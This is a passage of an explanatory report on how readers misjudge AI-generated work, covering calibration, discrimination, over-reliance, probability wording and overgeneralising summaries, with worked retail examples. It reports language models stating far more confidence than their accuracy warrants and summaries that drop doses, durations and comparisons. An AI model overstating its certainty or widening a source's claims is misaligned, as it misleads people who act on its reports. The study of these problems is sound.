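# How people misread AI-generated work, and what training reduces it

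## What a recipient has to judge, and how misreading is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. People now use them to write analyses, summaries and reports, and then make decisions based on the results. A recipient is anyone who reads such work and may act on it, whether or not they asked for it. Recipients misread the work when they think it covers more cases than it does, was checked more thoroughly than it was, or is more likely to be right than it is. Research on the problem comes mostly from human-factors engineering, psychology and human-computer interaction, and much of its vocabulary is older than LLMs.

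In an invented example, a retailer gives a model the records of 1,200 customers in one region. Those who received discounts in the spring were more likely to still be buying in the autumn. The model's confidence that the discounts raised retention (the share of customers who stay) is about 70%, but its report opens with "Discounts raise retention". A manager at head office reads that sentence and starts planning a national discount scheme.

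The scope of a claim is the set of cases, populations, times and conditions it applies to. Here that means 1,200 customers, one region, one spring and one kind of discount, none of which is in the sentence. The limits of the work are what it did not do, did not check or could not safely assume, and the conclusions it therefore cannot support. Suppose the shop did not assign the discounts at random, and the model never checked whether they had gone to the most loyal customers, who would have stayed anyway. That omission probably matters more than the sample size, and the manager cannot tell from the sentence that it happened. Certainty is how likely the claim is to be right. At 70%, there is a 30% chance that the discounts had no effect on retention or lowered it.

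If the discounts did nothing for those 1,200 customers, the output is false, and a manager who believes it is wrong. If they did work, the output is true of the customers in the data, but the manager can still go wrong by applying it to a region with different customers. More accurate models produce false output less often, but accuracy alone doesn't stop people from misreading true output, because the output would be the same. A manager can also be too certain: being 95% sure on evidence that justifies only 70% is a misjudgment even if discounts turn out to work everywhere. This mistake can be detected only across many claims, so it is measured with averages.

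### From the model's confidence to the manager's decision

Four quantities lie along the path from the analysis to the national scheme: model confidence, expressed confidence, reader confidence and action. Each can fail to match the one before it.

Model confidence is the probability that an answer is right, as measured from the model itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured it in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token (the unit of text a model produces) and rescaled them to sum to one. For short trivia answers, they showed a small version of GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". A business analysis has no single answer letter, so the 70% in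 the customer case would have to come from something like the true-or-false method. The figure itself may also be wrong. If a model assigns 90% to answers that are right 60% of the time, even an accurate report of its confidence will mislead readers.

Expressed confidence is the certainty that the model's words or stated numbers convey. Chat products do not usually display the model's internal probability, so readers have to infer it from the prose, which may not indicate it. A model could write "Discounts raise retention" whether its confidence was 55% or 99%. In a toy example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model's confidence in its answer is 0.46, but a reader who sees only the explanation estimates it at 0.95.

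Reader confidence is the probability that the recipient assigns to the output being right. Steyvers and colleagues define it as a judgement from the model's language alone, and found that people overrated answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. They chose multiple-choice questions that most participants knew little about, which isolates the effect of the words but means the participants were not typical readers. A manager who has run three discount schemes also draws on that experience when judging output about one, and may end up more or less sceptical than the text warrants.

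Acting on a claim is a further step, because belief alone does not determine what people do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and exploring what a system can do among the factors other than trust that influence reliance. The manager might think the claim only 60% likely and still run the scheme because discounts are cheap to try, or she might fully believe the claim and do nothing because there is no budget left.

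Researchers can observe the early steps much better than the late ones. In an experiment, they can ask for a probability after each answer and record the decision that follows. Outside the laboratory, they mostly have conversation logs. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), these logs document what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A log of the retailer's session would contain the report and perhaps a "thanks", but not the national scheme.

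### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated or felt confidence and the actual rate of being right. A well-calibrated judge who gives 0.8 to each of fifty answers should find about forty of them right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It requires sorting the answers into bins by confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and averaging those differences with larger bins counting for more:

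$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. For each bin, $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of its answers that are correct. A perfect score is zero, which means the two are equal in every bin.

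Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. Mean model confidence is 0.72 and mean reader confidence is 0.88. On average, then, the model's confidence is 0.02 too high and the reader's is 0.18 too high. ECE needs more than the averages, so suppose also that the confidences fall into bins like this:

| Whose confidence | Answers in bin | Right | Mean confidence | Share right |
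|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, higher bin | 60 | 51 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Model, lower bin | 40 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Reader, higher bin | 60 | 45 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Reader, lower bin | 40 | 25 | 0.76 | 0.625 |

The model's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.04. This is double the 0.02 difference in averages, because the model's confidence is too high in one bin and too low in the other, and absolute values do not cancel. The reader's ECE is 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.135 = 0.18, the same as the difference in averages, because the reader is too sure in both bins. Because ECE uses absolute values, you cannot tell from an ECE of 0.18 alone whether someone is too trusting or too doubtful.

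ECE also requires many answers. Steyvers and colleagues computed it for whole groups because each participant in their experiments judged 40 answers, too few to fill the bins. A group can look well calibrated while half its members are too sure and the other half are not sure enough.

The calibration gap is the difference between reader confidence and model confidence in the same answers, which in this example is 0.88 − 0.72 = 0.16. Steyvers and colleagues define the gap in their abstract as a difference in confidence, but their results report it as a difference in ECE, which here is 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.14. The two measures are close in this example but can differ more. If the model's confidence were 0.52 on every answer and the reader's were 0.88, the confidence gap would be 0.36 but the ECE gap would be zero, because the model would be underconfident by 0.18 and the reader overconfident by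 0.18.

A gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the reader's confidence is accurate. If the model's confidence had also averaged 0.88, the reader would have matched it exactly and both would have been wrong about the 70. Closing the gap helps the recipient only to the extent that the model's confidence was justified.

### Discrimination

A reader who gives 0.70 to every one of the 100 answers is perfectly calibrated and has no idea which 30 to check. What this reader lacks is discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a right answer picked at random has a higher confidence score than a wrong answer picked at random:

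$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{pos}}\,N_{\mathrm{neg}}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathrm{pos}}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\mathrm{neg}}} I(C_i > C_j)$$

$N_{\mathrm{pos}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{neg}}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ is the confidence in a right answer, and $C_j$ is the confidence in a wrong one. $I$ is 1 when the right answer has the higher confidence and 0 otherwise, though ties commonly count as a half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

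Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. If each answer has its bin's mean confidence, the reader's confidence is higher for the right answer in 675 pairs, tied in 1,050 and lower in 375, which gives an AUC of 0.57. The same calculation for the model gives 0.71. The model's probabilities therefore separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the reader's confidence does, even though the reader has seen the whole output. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

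Good discrimination can also go with poor calibration. Someone who gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one scores a perfect AUC but is far too sure of the wrong ones. Poor calibration is the easier of the two failings to correct. A person who learns that they are overconfident can lower all their ratings, but doing so would not help someone with poor discrimination find the 30 bad answers.

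### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Both are things a person does, so measuring them takes a decision as well as a probability. Suppose the reader has to accept or reject each of the 100 answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 21 | 9 | 30 |

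The over-reliance rate is 21/30, or 70%. The under-reliance rate is 7/70, or 10%. The reader makes the correct decision on 63 + 9 = 72 answers, and someone who accepted the whole lot unread would have made it on 70, so all that reading gained two answers. (Whether that makes the reader foolish is a separate matter, since accepting some wrong advice can be rational when checking is expensive.)

Published rates use different denominators. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the table, that is 21 of 84, or 25%, which sounds much milder than the 70% over-reliance rate but describes the same behaviour. The paper's own study shows that the two rates can diverge. Participants judged a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong.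 False trust was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer and 41.9% among people who also saw the reasoning trace, the working text that a model generates before it answers. It was lower with the trace because people accepted many more of the right answers, 76% against 61%. The paper's accuracy and recall figures imply that people accepted about 55% of the wrong answers with the trace and about 53% without it. With 25 people in each group, that two-point difference means little, but over-reliance did not go down.

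Acceptance is also poor evidence of influence. If the manager already believed in discounts, she would have agreed with the report whatever it did to her thinking. Nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Most experimenters therefore have people answer once, see the advice, and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this sequence, and found three rival ways of scoring the results. They differ even over cases in which the person ends up agreeing with the AI:

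| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
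| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view, used in 10 of the studies, compares only the advice and the final decision. The appropriateness view, used in another 10, counts only the cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice wrong, or the reverse. The dominance view, used in 2, classes the machine's influence as beneficial or detrimental, and it applies the term "over-reliance" even when good advice has corrected a person's mistake.

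The choice of measure changes the result. Suppose that before seeing the 30 wrong answers, the reader was wrong on 12 of those questions and right on 18. The reader then stayed wrong on the 12 and followed the bad advice on 9 of the 18. The traditional over-reliance rate is still 70%, because it counts all 21 cases. The appropriateness view counts only the 9 correct answers the reader gave up, out of 18, which gives 50%. A firm that wants to know how many errors get past its staff needs the first rate, while a researcher who wants to know how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing the output needs the second.

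All of this assumes that a person accepts or rejects an answer whole, but a reader can accept some parts of a report and reject others. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what to record when someone agrees with a model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation, or accepts one claim in a paragraph and doubts the next. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text the person keeps in their own, or whether the person reached their goal. But a person may keep text because it was right, and a scheme can fail for reasons unrelated to the report, so neither measure proves misplaced reliance.

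Planting errors is a cleaner method. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put plausible misinformation into the replies that 77 participants received while ranking survival items, summarising an article and planning a trip. They then checked how much of it reached the final submissions. This defines over-reliance clearly, even for long text that is partly right and partly wrong. But the method only tests whether people accept false output. It would miss a manager who read "Discounts raise retention", which may contain no error, and wrongly applied it to the whole country.

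### Why a questionnaire on trust measures neither

Asking people how far they trust a system is much easier than watching what they do with it. The survey in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is typical. People rated six statements, such as "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI", on a seven-point scale. None of the statements concerns a particular answer. A reader who accepts all 100 answers in the example and one who accepts only the 70 right ones could both sincerely rate every statement at 6, even though their over-reliance rates are 100% and zero respectively.

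*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) separates two things in research on explainable AI: trust, an attitude that researchers measure with surveys, and reliance, a behaviour they can observe. The evidence is that the two are too weakly related for one to stand in for the other. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) averaged the correlations that earlier studies had reported between questionnaire trust and people's dependence on automation. The weighted mean was 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the 0.71 came from six people. The published review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, adds that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

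That literature is largely about older automation, such as alerting systems and diagnostic aids. For LLMs, the relationship between trust and behaviour may depend on the interface. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool for asking questions about scholarly papers. With a plain interface, people who trusted the model more also edited its text less (r = 0.57). When the interface showed claims together with their evidence, trust and editing were not significantly correlated. A trust score that tracks behaviour in one product may therefore not do so in another.

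The questionnaires also have problems. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI on the field's most common trust scale. The scale was designed to measure one thing, but the ratings fitted two, trust and distrust, so a single total mixes separate attitudes. Trust surveys can still be useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports on a three-item scale whose scores changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was. The scores also predicted people's intention to rely on the system. The review also argues that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgement. To measure judgement, researchers have to ask people about individual answers, because only those replies can be compared with the truth.

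### Automation bias

Long before LLMs, aviation researchers described automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for information. Medical researchers later documented it in software that advises clinicians. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition that separates commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both. Correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Fluent, assured prose could plausibly make the bias worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly. The over-reliance rate was designed to measure commission errors. The manager's mistake about limits is closer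 to an omission error. The report raised no concern about which customers had received the discounts, so she never asked.

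## How certainty is lost or inflated between model and reader

In the retail example, the model's confidence was about 70%, but the manager read "Discounts raise retention" as close to a fact. The model may have used more confident wording than its own probabilities supported, or the manager may have read the wording as stronger than it was. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly on exam and quiz questions, because those have known answers.

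### From model confidence to words

The most direct test is to have a model answer a question and say how sure it is, then compare that stated confidence with its token probabilities and with whether the answer is correct. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, did this with five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their hardest test was MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. After each answer, they asked the model for the probability that the answer was right.

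| Model | Share right | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same answers. Llama's token probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so a usable measure of its uncertainty was lost when it put its confidence into words. Gemma's were far off, so even a faithful report of them would have misled a reader. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, all five models were still overconfident.

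On four easier tests, with tasks such as classifying news topics and answering school science questions, the models' stated confidence usually had a calibration error close to or below that of their token probabilities. The inflation was therefore worst where the models were most often wrong and readers most need a warning. These are small models of the kind people run on their own devices, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest ones.

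Larger commercial models have also been overconfident, though the evidence is less detailed. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that found overconfidence in successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over two years. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. Ulmer and colleagues also tested five commercial models themselves and found calibration errors of up to 44%.

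Models also rate an answer as more likely to be right when it appears to be their own. A chat model receives a conversation as turns labelled as the user's or the assistant's, and the assistant is the model itself. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the assistant's, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and later GPT-5.2. They measured confidence by the probability of the token "true", by a stated percentage, and by a rating in words from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average rise in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

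| Models and test | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Rating in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, MMLU (exam questions with four options) | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six models, MMLU without the options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six models, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six models, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

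The size of this "ownership bias" varies a lot between models. On MMLU, the stated percentages rose by 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and by 1.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The direction is surprising because chat models are also known to tend to agree with users, which would push confidence the other way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it appears to have generated. In the four-option test, the model had not chosen the answer. The researchers put each option into its turn, one after another. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% in the model's own turn, depending on the measure, and between 135% and 243% in the user's.

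The same paper proposes a simple remedy: show the model its answer as if the user had written it, then ask for its confidence. This lowered ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. Some of that gain comes from the design of the test, which made three of every four answers wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Average gains on the other three tests were smaller, at 0.06 to 0.18.

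Most of the miscalibration in that study came from an earlier stage. Developers first train a base model to continue text and then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. On MMLU, this further training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised the ECE of the token probabilities by 0.13, and the chat layout added another 0.03. Nearly everyone who reads a chatbot's output is reading a model that has had this treatment. (Whether other training can undo the damage is the subject of a later section.)

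Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why a model's explanations sound more certain than its probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between replies, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. Ownership bias fits the second conjecture well but does not rule out the first, because models learn to treat the assistant's turn as their own in the same stage of training that uses people's preferences.

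### From words to reader

Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, are still the fullest measurement of how readers interpret a model's words. The researchers recruited 301 native English speakers living in the United States, who each read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The first experiment, with 122 people, used the models' default explanations, and the second, with 179, used explanations reworded to sound more or less sure.

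The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment but on 85% of the larger sample they came from. Some of the readers' overconfidence may therefore reflect reasonable expectations of a model that normally does better.

| Model and questions | Measure | Model confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
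|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, readers were worse calibrated than all three models. The gap in ECE was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers were too sure. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, which was somewhat underconfident. The discrimination gap was large for all three. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 or higher, while readers reached about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

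The second experiment varied both certainty and length. Each explanation opened with a version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and was either long, short, or a bare statement without reasons. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Readers' confidence followed the wording for all three models, so people do respond to expressions of doubt when a model writes them. Confidence also rose with length, from bare statements to short explanations to long ones. But readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57), and the statistical test favoured no difference. Most participants could not have checked the reasons they were given, so a physicist reading a long explanation of a physics problem might well benefit more.

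The last column of the table gives the results when the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the wording was "not sure" up to a confidence of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. Calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models, and readers of GPT-4o mini were better calibrated than the model's own probabilities.

These gains come from a simulation in which Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the rule. No participant saw a full set of matched explanations. They also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which probably overstates the method's benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the GPT-3.5 figures were an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, a smaller but still clear improvement over the default explanations. In a further experiment, 81 people read explanations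 that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had rewritten in less formulaic language, and the gains were similar.

Matched wording helped people see which of the model's answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they did not know enough to replace the doubtful ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

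All three models are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, PaLM 2 from 2023 and GPT-4o mini from 2024, and newer models may give more accurate probabilities or write less assured explanations. The findings about readers will probably hold for longer, because readers can respond to length and to the words "I am sure" whichever model wrote the text. But people may read chatbots' answers differently after several more years of using them.

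### Why probability words are a poor channel

Matched wording relies on phrases such as "somewhat sure", which people interpret differently. Ulmer and colleagues report that human readings and uses of "possible" range from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. That average describes few readers. In the studies that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses as its human benchmark, one group of people put "possible" near zero and another put it near 50%.

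Readers agree more about "likely", enough for it to appear on standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several psychological studies and found that readers took "likely" to mean a probability of 0.66 on average, and "very likely" 0.85. Individual readers could still differ widely, with one taking "likely" to mean barely better than even and another almost certain.

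Context shifts the meaning too. Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave the same word a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were serious. "Possible" deafness sounded more probable than "possible" insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. People also hedge to be polite, especially to those above them. A manager used to tactful subordinates might read "this may suggest a problem" in a model's report as a firm warning or as a formality.

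Misreading a model's stated confidence can lose money even when that confidence is justified. Suppose a model writes "likely" whenever its confidence is 0.60. It labels 100 proposed discount schemes as likely to work, and 60 of them would. The manager reads "likely" as 0.80, so on these claims the model's ECE is zero and hers is 0.20. A scheme that works earns £100,000 and one that fails loses £200,000, so a scheme is worth running only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. At 0.80, each scheme would earn £40,000 on average, but at the actual rate of 0.60 it loses £20,000. If she runs all 100, she expects to make £4 million but loses £2 million.

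The manager could correct for this if she learned that the model's "likely" stands for 0.60. But if the model wrote "likely" for everything between 0.55 and 0.80, she would lose discrimination, the ability to tell more probable outcomes from less probable ones, and could not correct for that. A scheme with a 0.60 chance should be dropped and one with a 0.75 chance is worth running, but the model would call both "likely".

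Models and people define words for probability in broadly similar ways. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". On average the models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was over "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Most models also put "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people do. If such a model uses "unlikely" for a risk at the level it assigned to the word, a typical reader will underestimate that risk. To test consistency, the researchers also had each model turn a number into a word and then the word back into a number. The results from a few models were indistinguishable from chance.

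A model can define an uncertainty phrase the way people do and still use it differently. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o include such phrases in its answers to science questions, then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answer was right. The number for "almost certain" was 0.68, against an average human reading of 0.92. "Very likely" was 0.36 against 0.85, and "likely" was zero against 0.66. These numbers are fitted weights, not success rates, and the weight for a rare phrase can be unstable, so the zero does not mean that every "likely" answer was wrong. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o usually wrote that it was "sure" or "confident", so any weaker phrase, even "very likely", was a sign of possible error that readers would miss if they took the phrase at its ordinary meaning.

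The same researchers also tested how well people's average readings of the phrases separated right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 on several sets of questions, the readings did better than chance in seven of eight cases. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUC was 0.41, so a reader who interpreted the phrases in the usual way would have done worse than by guessing.

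### Who is unsure, and how fast the answer comes

A model can hedge in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). Kim, Liao and colleagues compared the two in *"I'm not sure, but..."* (2024), an early experiment on how people rely on a model's answers. The first-person hedge made people less confident in the answers and less likely to agree with them. The impersonal hedge had a weaker effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. This does not establish that the two hedges differ, because effects of similar size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

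Later work has done little to settle the matter. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, found only three studies of how a system expresses confidence. One compared "I'm not sure, but..." with "The answer is...", which tests whether hedging matters but not whether first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Steyvers and colleagues' reworded explanations also mostly used the first person. The evidence that first-person doubt lowers readers' confidence is therefore reasonably good, at least for short questions. It is still an open question whether impersonal wording such as "the evidence is unclear" works as well. That question matters more for analyses and reports, where writers conventionally avoid "I".

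Readers also pick up cues that no one put into the text. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the basic version, participants judged which of two noisy images contained a faint striped patch. They then watched another agent do the same task and rated how confident it seemed in each choice. The agent was supposedly either a person or a robot, but the same rules generated its choices and response times in both cases.

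People's ratings of an agent's confidence depended on how quickly it responded, how difficult the task was and whether its choice was right. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, a press account that quotes Colombatto, reports that quick responses looked more confident. People also rated the AI as more confident than the human when the two behaved identically. This effect appeared in a general-knowledge quiz and was weaker when the task was to judge emotions. It changed when participants were led to believe different things about the agents' abilities, which suggests that some of the confidence people see in a machine comes from what they already believe about it.

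People tend to answer faster when they are sure, so speed is a sensible cue to their confidence, but it is much less reliable with machines. In two of the experiments, the response times varied at random around a quarter of a second and held no information about whether the choice was right. A chatbot's speed depends partly on how busy the servers are and how long the reply is.

Participants rated how confident the agent seemed, which is different from readers' confidence in what it says, since a person can find an agent very sure of itself and still think it is wrong. Colombatto and Fleming do report that these impressions affected how trustworthy people found the agent and how they worked with it. But their agents made single choices without giving reasons, and speed may have a smaller effect when people have a whole report to read.

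### Whether printing a number solves the problem

Since words are so unreliable, a model could instead print a probability beside each answer. The manager would then no longer mistake 0.60 for 0.80, and in the example above she would have saved £2 million. Ulmer and colleagues note that readers tend to prefer receiving numbers, even though speakers prefer to use words. Any further benefit to the reader depends on how the number varies from one answer to the next.

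Two hypothetical models each give 100 answers, 80 of them right. The first prints 80% beside every answer. The second prints 95% beside 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% beside the other 40, of which 23 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A reader with time to check 40 answers can't use the first model's ratings to choose which ones, so she will find about 8 of its 20 errors. With the second model, she can check the 40 low-rated answers and find 17. The AUC is 0.5 for the first model and 0.78 for the second, which is about what GPT-4o mini's probabilities achieved on Steyvers and colleagues' trivia questions. Even with the second model, she can't use the ratings to tell the 3 wrong answers marked 95% from the 57 right ones.

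A calibrated 80% is therefore most useful for decisions that depend on the overall error rate, such as whether to rely on the answers at all. Readers still need to check the answers and be able to do so. Wording matched to the model's confidence works like a rough confidence score with three levels, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments it did not make people's own answers more accurate.

The reliability of a confidence figure also depends on how it was produced. A model's stated percentage may be badly inflated, as it was on MMLU-Pro. Token probabilities are often better, but they depend on the method of calculation. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed them with and without rescaling the valid options to sum to one, and the resulting ECE differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, it was 0.891 with one method and 0.066 with the other. Models can also fail to state a number.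 Under one wording of the instructions, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure for only 0.2% of its answers on a sentiment test. A printed 80% looks equally precise however it was produced. A later section covers tests of such displays on readers.

A number also has to be attached to a specific claim. If "70%" appeared next to "Discounts raise retention", the manager could easily read it as the chance that a national scheme would work, which the model never estimated.

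## How a claim comes to seem broader than the work behind it

The sentence "Discounts raise retention" omits the region, season and kind of discount studied. A model can leave out such details when it turns a result into a conclusion, and a reader can overlook more when interpreting that conclusion. Researchers have measured both steps, mainly with summaries of medical and psychological studies. Mathematics offers clearer examples because people can misunderstand what was proved even when a checked proof leaves almost no doubt that the claim is true.

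### Three changes of wording

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) describes three changes that broaden a conclusion. For the retailer, suppose that 68% of the customers who received discounts in the spring were still buying in the autumn, compared with 60% of the others.

| Change | Narrower sentence | Wider sentence |
|---|---|---|
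| Quantified to generic | In this sample, 68% of customers who received discounts kept buying, against 60% of the others | Customers who receive discounts keep buying |
| Past tense to present | 68% of customers who received discounts kept buying | 68% of customers who receive discounts keep buying |
| Description to recommendation | Customers who received discounts were more likely to keep buying | The company should offer discounts |

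A generic is a present-tense generalisation with no quantity attached. "Customers who receive discounts keep buying" could refer to some customers, most or all, so a reader can't tell from it that 32% of those with discounts left. The change of tense is harder to notice because the sentence still includes the figure. But the 68% came from one spring, and the present tense makes it sound like a standing rate that should hold next spring too. The recommendation goes furthest beyond the data. Whether the company should offer discounts depends on what they cost and what else the money could buy, and the model had no records of either.

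"Discounts raise retention" is a generic, and it also makes a causal claim, a change that this scheme does not count. The records show that discounts and retention went together, but "raise" means that one caused the other. That may be the most expensive change for this retailer, because the shop did not assign the discounts at random. A summary could avoid all three listed changes and still mislead the manager about cause.

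In real summaries the changes are easy to miss. One medical abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood-sugar control in these patients. It left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and a doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that they were missing.

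Any of these changes can be legitimate. Scientists study samples to learn about everyone else, and a generic claim may be justified when many studies agree. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this, but they are concerned about models that broaden a conclusion when the user asked only for a summary.

### How often models widen what they summarise

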